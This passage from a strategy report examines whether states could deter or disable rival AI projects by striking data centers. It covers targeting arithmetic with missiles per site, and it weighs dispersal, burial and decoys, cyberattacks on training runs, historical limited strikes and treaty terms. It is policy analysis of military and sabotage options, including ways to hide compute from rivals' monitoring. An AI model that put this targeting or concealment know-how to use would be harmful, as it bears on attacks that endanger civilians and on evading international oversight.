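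The result changes if a strike could start a war. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of leading to a war that kills 100,000 people, that risk adds 5,000 expected deaths per strike, wherever the campuses are. Total expected deaths per year are then 52 with campuses near cities and 251 with remote ones. Remote siting helps once a strike is coming, but before that, its value depends on how much more likely it makes a strike and how likely the strike is to lead to war.

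Leaving campuses near cities to discourage an attack would be hard to justify, because it protects the chips by putting civilians at risk. If the campuses did military work, leaving them there could also breach the duty to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas where feasible.

### More harm for each chip destroyed

Moving frontier chips into ordinary cloud sites also puts them among civilian services. If a share *a* of a site's computing power is used for frontier AI, destroying the site removes (1 − *a*)/*a* watts of other computing for each watt of frontier AI computing. That is about 0.05 watts at a campus where *a* is 95 percent, and 9 watts, or 171 times as much, at a cloud site where *a* is 10 percent.

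An attacker trying to limit the harm would start with the dedicated campuses. The table shows a hypothetical country with 10 gigawatts of frontier AI compute, measured as IT power. Dedicated campuses hold 6 of those gigawatts, sites split evenly between AI and other work hold 3, and ordinary cloud sites hold 1.

| Sites destroyed | Frontier AI removed | Other computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated campuses | 6 gigawatts (60%) | 0.3 gigawatts |
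| Evenly split sites as well | 9 gigawatts (90%) | 3.3 gigawatts |
| Ordinary cloud sites as well | 10 gigawatts (100%) | 12.3 gigawatts |

Raising the share of AI compute disabled from 60 to 90 percent multiplies the loss of other computing by more than ten. Disabling the last tenth of the AI compute causes nearly three times as much of this loss as disabling everything before it. The real harm would probably rise faster than the table suggests, because the surviving sites would run out of room for displaced customers. Striking more sites would also endanger more staff and neighbors.

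The legal effect of this mixing depends on who attacks. On the ICRC's view, every civilian server in the building makes the attack harder to justify. On the American view, servers in the same indivisible building do not count as civilian harm once the building is a military objective. Chinese companies that mixed their AI chips with banking systems would therefore gain less legal protection from an American attack than the table suggests. The attacker would still have to count foreseeable deaths and injuries from the loss of civilian services.

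## Whether dispersal and hardening defeat deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to disable the project. This deterrence works only while the project is easy to disable. A government that believes the threat could give up its bid, but it could also spread, bury and hide its chips until rivals can no longer carry out the threat.

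### Why the threat might be believable

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can threaten frontier projects with sabotage because the chips are costly, slow to replace and housed in visible buildings. In March 2025 they estimated that building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and would cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage an underground site during construction.

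They want governments to preserve this vulnerability through formal understandings not to fortify AI projects. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other's nuclear weapons. But missile defenses had no commercial use, whereas companies already spread data centers over many sites because they can't get enough power in one place. A ban on dispersal would have to distinguish the sites a company needs from those built only to survive an attack.

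### How the threat rewards hiding

Threatening to attack concentrated computing gives its owner a reason to disperse it. Iran, under the threat of attack, spread its nuclear program over many sites and put the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that distributed training, hidden data centers and underground sites would make an AI project harder to see and an attack less likely to succeed. The owner could then discourage attacks by making them likely to fail, a strategy called deterrence by denial, and could also promise massive retaliation. They call this approach risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear rules about what would provoke an attack.

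Hiding also makes it harder to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. A government might know where every large data center is without knowing which one is running a dangerous project.

Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, doubts that the threat of sabotage is believable even now. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is convincing for a Chinese attack on the United States, because China has few conventional weapons that can reach that far. It is less convincing for an American attack on China, because the United States has enough long-range missiles to hit hundreds of small Chinese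 sites, although it might have to fight through China's air defenses first. Stopping one company's project might also require hitting only five sites rather than hundreds.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, concludes that sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept making progress. He concedes that this is a small sample.

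*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the threat may also weaken over time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work.) Better algorithms and chips don't depend on large data centers, so a developer will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without one. According to figures in earlier sections, better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, and chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If both trends continue, the power needed for a given result will fall about 4.5-fold a year, and work that takes a one-gigawatt campus today would fit on a 10-megawatt site in about three years.

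By then, however, the largest campuses would be doing far more. Small hidden sites will soon be enough if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability. But if the danger comes from being well ahead of everyone else, a project may still need the largest campuses, and rivals could still threaten it.

### What Hendrycks and Khoja answer

In reply to these critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) repeats that frontier data centers are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. This argument is strong for gigawatt campuses but weaker for 50-megawatt sites, which need far less cooling.

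They also argue that the threat of sabotage works even without an attack if it makes a project harden its sites, because hardening uses resources that could have gone to research. How much would be lost is uncertain. By the older estimate, training across 150 sites could waste nearly two-thirds of the owner's computing, but dispersal would waste little if the small losses in Google's 2026 tests hold for large models at many sites.

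A third reply is that a government which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate has shown hostile intent, so its rivals could justify stronger action. Burying a gigawatt of chips might well look hostile, but spreading them out is much weaker evidence of hostile intent, because companies do it to find power. Since Iran hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026, any owner can also say that its concrete and interceptors are for stopping drones.

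Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in an earlier essay that a state has little reason to obey a MAIM threat, because it loses its AI program whether it stops or continues and suffers an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because growing interference would slow the project and could push it away from the riskiest methods. They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

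Their other replies depend on dispersal to different degrees.

| Objection | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja | How dispersal affects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead in AI won't bring dominance | A recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one | A hidden project could gain that lead before rivals noticed |
| No clear line separates safe from dangerous projects | A recursion is a usable line, and vague threats can deter too | Rivals must still detect the recursion, which is harder at scattered sites |
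| Victims may not know whom to punish, and retaliation may fail | MAIM works by striking first, so it needs neither attribution nor retaliation | The attacker must know in advance where to strike |
| Governments may not recognize the danger in time | Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks | Spies might find sites that satellites miss |
| Threatening sabotage is coercive | Seeking total dominance is the real aggression | None |

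Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many complaints about MAIM apply to any race to superintelligence. For example, poor intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack whether or not anyone had announced a doctrine. They have a point, but a doctrine that expects governments to strike first could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

Mazarr proposes protecting AI projects instead of keeping them vulnerable. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, and each would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its own. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

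Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when each side kept nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither had to fire early for fear of losing them. The comparison fits AI only in part, because a surviving missile can remain unused in its submarine for decades, while a surviving AI project can go on to build the system its rivals fear. Mazarr is less worried by this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains complete control.

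### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney published a review that breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

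Multiplying these gives about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Dispersal and burial matter to the third claim because the United States might continue developing AI if it could still train models underground or across many sites. Delaney answers that computing is very centralized now and that moving it would take time, money and effort. China could also insert malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so, which would make American commanders reluctant to rely on them. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years, however many sites it used, but China would have to accept the consequences of a nuclear attack on the United States.

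The 60 percent for the second claim looks high for an attack on data centers alone. Destroying 90 percent of installed chips would cause a delay of about two months, according to the simple calculation in the section on delays. To cause a six-month delay, China would probably have to attack the factories in Taiwan as well, keep striking, or corrupt the research itself. Delaney also treats the claims as largely independent, but China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight on. If hardening halved the second probability and cut the third to 40 percent (invented figures), the total would fall to about 8 percent.

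Delaney ends with two opposite lists of policies. The first, for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, is to build data centers in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside projects and disrupt them without missiles. The second, for people who prefer the race, is to harden data centers, invest in distributed training and promise severe retaliation. A government that hardened its data centers while relying on MAIM to restrain its rivals would be mixing the two lists.

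### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Crews would have moved each missile, along with dummies, among 23 shelters so that Soviet planners never knew which one held it. Destroying every missile would have taken at least 4,600 Soviet warheads instead of 200, and destroying half would have taken about 2,300. President Reagan dropped the plan in 1981, partly because of local opposition and its cost of over $30 billion.

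The plan relied on shelters being much cheaper than missiles and looking the same whether they were full or empty. Data centers meet neither condition. At the $9 billion per gigawatt implied by Epoch AI's hypothetical training network, 22 empty decoys for a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion. The decoys would also have to use power and give off heat, or infrared images would show which campus was real. Together they would need 22 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at all 99 sites on Epoch AI's late-2026 list. That electricity would cost $11.6 billion a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, and an owner with that much power would do better to buy chips for the empty halls.

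Ordinary data centers would make cheaper shelters because other people have already paid for them. The United States has about 2,900 in operation. Suppose the government hid a gigawatt of AI chips in 100 of them, 10 megawatts at each. The table shows how many sites an attacker would have to hit to destroy 90 percent of the chips, if the attacker never mistakenly ruled out a site that had them. The table assumes six missiles per site, three for each of two aimpoints.

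| Ordinary data centers the attacker can rule out | Sites to hit | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,610 | 15,660 |
| 90% | 342 | 2,052 |
| 99% | about 115 | 690 |
| All | 90 | 540 |

Without good intelligence, the attack would take about three times as many missiles as the United States had left after the war with Iran. With very good intelligence, hiding the compute would add only 150 missiles to the number needed. Electricity use and cooling equipment would help an attacker shorten the list of possible targets, though a 10-megawatt site is near the limit of what satellites can reliably pick out. Each wrong guess would also destroy ordinary servers that hospitals and banks might depend on, which would make the attack harder to justify.

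The attacker has a large cost advantage. For each support building that dispersal adds, the attacker needs three more missiles. At the price of a JASSM cruise missile, all three would cost under $8 million, probably less than the building and its equipment. No plausible amount of dispersal would make the missiles more expensive than the chips they destroy. Dispersal would defeat the threat only if the attacker ran out of missiles, couldn't find the sites, or wouldn't start a war on that scale.

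### The temptation to strike early

Hardening takes time, and a rival that sees it begin may attack before it is finished. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the project being hardened is dangerous. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 points to the attacker, and any strike subtracts 20 points for retaliation and the risk of war. A strike today has a 90 percent chance of success, so its expected value is 16 points (0.4 × 0.9 × 100 − 20). If the attacker waits, it learns whether the project is dangerous and strikes only if it is.

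| Chance that a later strike works | Value of striking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no hardening) | 16 | 28 |
| 60% | 16 | 16 |
| 40% | 16 | 8 |

Without hardening, the attacker does better to wait. If the attacker expects hardening to push a later strike's chance of success below 60 percent, it does better to strike now, even though the project will probably turn out to be harmless. But if a strike loses the attacker 40 points instead of 20, attacking now has a value of −4, and attacking after heavy hardening is worth nothing. Hardening then protects the project without provoking a strike. War between nuclear powers could easily be harmful enough to meet this condition.

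Israel faced a similar choice. In 2012 its defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved centrifuges into Fordow. Israel continued to use sabotage and assassination but did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025. Leaders do consider whether they will soon lose the chance to strike, but they may let it pass when war looks too damaging.

Of the ways to protect compute, burial gives a rival the most time to act before it is complete. OpenAI's campus at Abilene was expected to take about two years to build, so a buried equivalent could take six to ten years if burial multiplies construction time by three to five, the ratio given by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a country's stock of chips kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 256-fold in six years, and a tunnel designed for today's largest campus would hold very little of it. Attacking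 the tunnel during construction would also accomplish little, because the chips would still be elsewhere.

Dispersal has no such obvious moment, because a company adds one ordinary-looking site after another, and satellites can't detect the software that lets the sites train a model together. A rival that waited for proof of a military purpose might wait until the network was finished.

Concealing data centers carries a different risk, because it would make states less sure what their rivals can do. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of such uncertainty. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A hidden project that is years from success could still provoke an attack if a rival thinks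 it is nearly finished.

### Why cyberattack is a different kind of threat

Distance and rock do not stop the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to missiles, so burial gives no protection against them. Dispersal can help or hurt the defender, depending on how much the sites have in common.

Suppose a project has ten sites, and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables a site's software. If all ten run the same software, the chance that one flaw disables them all is 30 percent. If each runs different software and the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.0006 percent (0.3^10), but the chance of losing at least one is 97 percent. Using different software therefore makes total failure much less likely but smaller failures more frequent. A project that trains one model across many sites may have to give up some of this protection,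 because the sites need compatible software and connections to each other.

Abecassis uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, to show how hard it is to reach every machine. The worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips come from several makers and many companies operate them, so defenders might notice an attack and switch off the power before the attack spread. If the attacker only corrupted a training run, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint, though it might not notice subtle damage for some time.

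Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. They also expect major projects to use AI systems to find and fix their own security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage both stopped working, only missiles would remain, which they think would make the balance dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity could therefore make MAIM more violent, so Delaney's suggestions for its supporters include stopping short of the strictest protection. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, though.

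Even a cyberattack might lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A covert attack makes such a response less likely, because the victim may not know who was responsible, but also makes it harder for the attacker to send the warning that MAIM is supposed to deliver.

### What would persuade each side

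Neither side has published a test that would settle the dispute, but some can be inferred from their arguments. A developer would seriously weaken the physical case for MAIM by training a leading model across a hundred small sites, or by running a gigawatt of chips inside a mountain. Nobody had done either by late 2026. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes a fallback in which states that value mutual vulnerability could agree to centralize their computing even when they no longer need to. The case for MAIM would then depend on a treaty and inspections, because the technology would no longer keep projects exposed.

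The critics would be most persuaded by a government that slowed its AI program because a rival threatened sabotage, or by an attack that stopped a leading project for many months despite the owner's efforts to move the work. Mazarr says that neither American nor Chinese leaders now seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat, but that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. Such a threshold would also weaken his case, which assumes gradual progress.

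Abecassis would move the line that provokes sabotage to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centers. A rule against large concentrations would encourage developers to split their chips among many sites, but a rule about chip production would apply wherever the chips ended up.

A long peace would be little evidence that MAIM works or fails. If no government made an open bid for superintelligence and no one attacked a data center, supporters could credit the threat of sabotage. Critics could reply that nobody had believed the threat, or that governments had held back because they feared losing control of their own AI.

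## How the required strike compares with past limited strikes

Governments have bombed other countries' weapons programs several times without starting a long war. Supporters of a strike on AI compute can cite these cases as precedents, but most of the strikes were very small.

| Strike | Places hit | Weapons | Duration | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on the Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | 1 site | 16 bombs | About 2 minutes | Keep Iraq from making nuclear weapons |
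| US and UK on Iraq (Desert Fox), December 1998 | 97 targets | 415 cruise missiles and about 600 bombs | 4 nights | Weaken Iraq's weapons programs and its threat to neighbors |
| Israel on a reactor in Syria, September 2007 | 1 site | Bombs from eight aircraft | One night | None until Israel admitted the raid in 2018 |
| US on Shayrat air base, Syria, April 2017 | 1 site | 59 cruise missiles | One night | Deter chemical attacks |
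| US, UK and France on Syria, April 2018 | 3 sites | 105 missiles | One night | Deter chemical attacks |
| US on Iran, June 2025 | 3 sites | About 75 guided weapons | 25 minutes | Destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium |
| US campaign against Iran, from February 2026 | More than 13,000 targets | Over 2,100 long-range missiles, plus guided bombs | 39 days | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon |

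Most of these counts come from the attackers, though the missile numbers for 2026 are CSIS estimates. In the two largest cases, a "target" can be a single radar or building, so the 13,000 targets were spread across far fewer sites. Attackers and defenders also disagree about how many missiles were shot down. In 2018, Russia said Syria had shot down 71 of the missiles, while the Pentagon said Syria had shot down none.

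The small strikes used many weapons per site. In 2018 the allies fired 76 of their 105 missiles at one research complex of a few buildings near Damascus, and the whole strike averaged 35 missiles per site. At that rate, hitting the 155 sites in the middle estimate for 90 percent of China's AI compute would take about 5,400 missiles, roughly all the Tomahawks and JASSMs the United States had left after the war with Iran. The earlier calculation gave 930 to 2,170. Planners of a small strike can use extra missiles to avoid an embarrassing failure, so 35 per site is probably too high for a large campaign, but it is a reason to doubt the low end of the earlier range.

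### What kept the small strikes limited

Five of the seven operations hit three sites or fewer, and each of those five operations ended within a night. The attackers usually made clear that they didn't plan to continue. Jim Mattis, then the US defense secretary, called the 2018 attack a "one-time shot". Before the 2017 strike, American officers warned the Russian forces stationed at the base, because killing Russians could have brought a much stronger power into the fight.

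The smallest strikes also did little damage to air defenses, so the victim had less reason to fear that more bombers were coming. In Desert Fox, by contrast, about a third of the targets were air defenses, and others were command posts and units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. American officials still called the operation limited, which makes it the best example of how large a strike can be and still plausibly be called that.

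The American strike on Iran in June 2025 looks smaller than it was. The bombers spent so little time over Iran partly because Israel had been attacking Iranian air defenses for nine days. If the American and Israeli operations are counted together, they were a war of nearly two weeks with hundreds of targets.

The countries attacked also helped keep these strikes limited. An attacker can choose few targets and announce that it has finished, but the other side decides whether to keep fighting. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and was in no position to fight a second war. In 2007 Israel kept silent and Syria denied ever having had a reactor, which spared Syria's president from having to retaliate. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar but gave warning first, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so.

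### No precedent against a nuclear-armed great power

None of these strikes hit the homeland of a nuclear-armed great power. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do little damage to the United States itself. Ukraine has attacked bases deep inside Russia, including some that house nuclear-capable bombers, but it did so during a full-scale war that Russia had started.

The United States considered a limited strike on China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test. A State Department study predicted that an attack would put the facilities out of action for a few years at best, and warned that the United States might not know where all of them were. President Johnson's advisers decided against it. The targets then were a handful of sites in a country without nuclear weapons, so deciding to strike China today would be much harder.

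The closest recent case involves two smaller nuclear powers, India and Pakistan. On May 7, 2025, India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in 25 minutes. It said it had attacked only terrorist camps, had avoided military facilities and did not want to escalate. But within three days the two countries were firing missiles and drones at each other's military bases, and India had struck several Pakistani air bases. A ceasefire on May 10 ended the fighting, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

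According to the Modern War Institute article, being on home territory should protect most American and Chinese data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". That protection comes from the attacker's fear of retaliation as well as from distance, and it doesn't depend on the number of interceptors around a data center.

### Where the four aims fall on this scale

The strikes needed for the four aims described at the start of the report vary in size as much as the past strikes do. The estimates below assume three weapons per aimpoint against weak defenses and seven against strong ones. They also assume six aimpoints per site in the first two rows and an average of two per site in the third.

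| Aim | Sites | Weapons | Past strikes of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one declared site | 1 | 18 to 42 | Osirak, Syria in 2017 |
| Disable one company's project | 5 to 13 | 90 to 550 | Between Syria in 2018 and Desert Fox |
| Remove 90% of national compute | 80 to 490 | 480 to 6,900 | From Desert Fox to the 2026 campaign |
| Keep that compute disabled | Grows with each new site | No fixed number | The 2026 campaign or longer |

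The low end of the range for one company is based on the five American sites where Epoch AI names OpenAI as a user, and the high end on the 13 that Google owns. Both counts could be too low because many rental deals are secret. The range for national compute covers both countries, and its high end exceeds what the United States had left of its two main long-range missiles.

The strike needed for the last aim grows quickly. If a country's chips double every nine months and the new ones go into sites of the same size, the attacker has to hit as many sites again within nine months, and twice as many in the following nine. None of the limited strikes in the table involved a target that kept doubling in size.

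An American attack on one coastal site in China might need only missiles fired from the sea. An attack on the western hubs would probably have to start by hitting China's air defenses, so it would lack one of the main features that kept the earlier strikes limited.

### When a strike stops being enforcement

Enforcing an agreement means making a violator comply with it. A strike can plausibly do that if there is an agreed rule, someone other than the attacker can confirm the breach, and the strike hits what broke the rule. Few past strikes meet all three conditions. Osirak was a declared reactor under international inspection, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing it. The Syrian reactor was a better case, since Syria had hidden it from the inspectors it had agreed to admit. But Israel never reported it to them, and they did not conclude until 2011 that the ruined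 building was very likely a reactor.

Desert Fox was the most explicit attempt at enforcement, because it responded to Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. The United States estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile program by at least a year. But the inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years, so the attack also ended the monitoring of Iraq's weapons program.

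For AI, the label could fit an attack on one cluster that breaks a training limit, or on the few sites of one project if inspectors had shown that all of them were involved. It stops fitting somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. To remove 90 percent of a country's compute, an attacker would have to destroy mostly sites that had broken no rule, which is closer to disarming the country. Sustained denial fits even less well, unless the attacker says what the other government must do to make the attacks stop.

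A strike should arguably be judged by its purpose instead of its size. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can keep a war limited by observing boundaries that both recognize. Attacking only data centers, and no leaders, cities or nuclear forces, might be such a boundary, whether the strike covered five sites or a hundred. The 1991 Gulf War offers some support. The coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq, but it stopped once Iraqi troops had left Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad.

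Iraq, unlike China, could not threaten the American homeland while it waited to see where the coalition would stop. Chinese leaders who saw missiles destroying their radars would have to judge within minutes whether their nuclear forces were next. A narrow purpose can keep a large strike limited only if the country under attack believes that purpose is real, which becomes harder as the attack spreads beyond data centers.

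### What CNAS recommends

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, caused an argument about such strikes in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the US-China rivalry. It recommends that the US government hold a scenario exercise on how and when it might act to keep China from getting AGI.

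Several accounts went further. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes that advice to the author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* is an AI-generated summary that the organization says does not represent its official views.

Stokes proposes that government agencies prepare for a possible strike, including a preventive one. He wants them to work out in advance which facilities they would attack and with what weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war. None of the nine recommendations in CNAS's executive summary is to carry out a strike. The passages that TechRadar quotes describe missiles and bombs as the "final option", after sabotage and cyberattack, and as the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

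Other parts of the study weaken the case for ordering a strike. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might take time or fail. It also cautions that AGI may not arrive at one observable moment, in which case a president would have no obvious deadline for acting. Its other recommendations include talks with China about AI and better tracking of the inputs to AGI.

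RAND has run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants, guided by a simulated national security adviser, respond to an acute security crisis over AI. An exercise on intervention would be more useful if it specified the size of the strike instead of just offering the option to "strike the data centers", because people who would approve an attack on one site might refuse one on 155.

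The Chinese reaction is some evidence of how China would interpret an attacker's stated purpose. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a state-run newspaper, calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that a country that can label data centers a strategic threat could do the same to chip plants and power grids. A peacetime commentary doesn't show what the government would do in a crisis, but this one treats a narrow strike on AI as part of a wider effort to hold China back, which is the interpretation an attacker would most need to prevent.

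### Agreement terms that would shrink the strike

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would make a small strike more feasible, though its main purpose is to make any strike unnecessary. The United States and China would lead the executive council that governs it. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and devices built into the chips might later replace some inspections. A state that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions before more forceful measures.

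The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could pass 10^22 calculations, the level above which a training run needs approval, in 18 days, and would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better algorithms, because they estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, 16 chips could achieve in about 67 days what takes five years today, and the limit on unmonitored groups would have to be much lower.

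This rule would move chips into a known list of facilities. The size of those facilities greatly affects how many missiles a strike would need, as the hypothetical country with a million chips shows. Before any agreement, half of its chips are on five campuses and half are at fifty small sites. The table assumes six aimpoints at a site with 100,000 chips, two at a site with 10,000, and three missiles per aimpoint.

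| Terms | Sites to hit for 90% | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 45 | 330 |
| All chips at ten declared sites of 100,000 | 9 | 162 |
| All chips at declared sites of at most 10,000 | 90 | 540 |

A cap on unmonitored clusters therefore reduces the size of the required strike, while a cap on the size of declared sites increases it. Capping site size would leave a violator who seized one site with fewer chips, but it would delay the violator only slightly, because 10,000 H100s could still exceed the draft's ceiling in about three days.

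A register of chips would also give an attacker less reason to hit extra buildings in case they hold a hidden reserve, provided inspectors can account for nearly every chip the country has bought or made. Scher and colleagues would build the register from supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because each government would otherwise assume the other was hiding some.

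Siting rules could reduce the number of weapons needed and the harm to bystanders. An agreement might require declared sites to be above ground, away from cities and without missile defenses. With six aimpoints, a strike takes 42 missiles against strong defenses and 18 against weak ones. Banning missile defenses would also leave sites exposed to anyone else with drones, and few owners would accept that after the attacks in the Gulf.

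A government might refuse the rest of these terms for much the same reason. An enemy could use a list of declared sites to choose targets in a war that had nothing to do with AI. Iraq's experience supports this fear. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors within two weeks of the June 2025 strikes.

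Rivals have accepted some of this exposure before. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia told each other where their long-range nuclear missiles were based and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Each still had submarines that the other could not find, so neither side's security depended on its declared bases. An agreement that listed nearly all AI chips would leave neither side with a comparable hidden reserve. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and such an agreement would require the opposite.

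The same terms would leave China more exposed than the United States, because China has few conventional weapons that can reach American sites. China could ask to keep its sites far inland, but the United States would then again need a large strike to disable them. The United States also has reasons to refuse the agreement, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors.

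They also chose to let existing chips keep running so that people could go on using current AI models. That leaves little time to respond if a government expels the inspectors, because sanctions usually take months or years to work, while a declared site with 100,000 H100s could pass the training ceiling in about seven hours. Dismantling the chips and their factories would give other states much more warning, because a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But governments would lose the AI services they already rely on, so they would find those terms even harder to accept.
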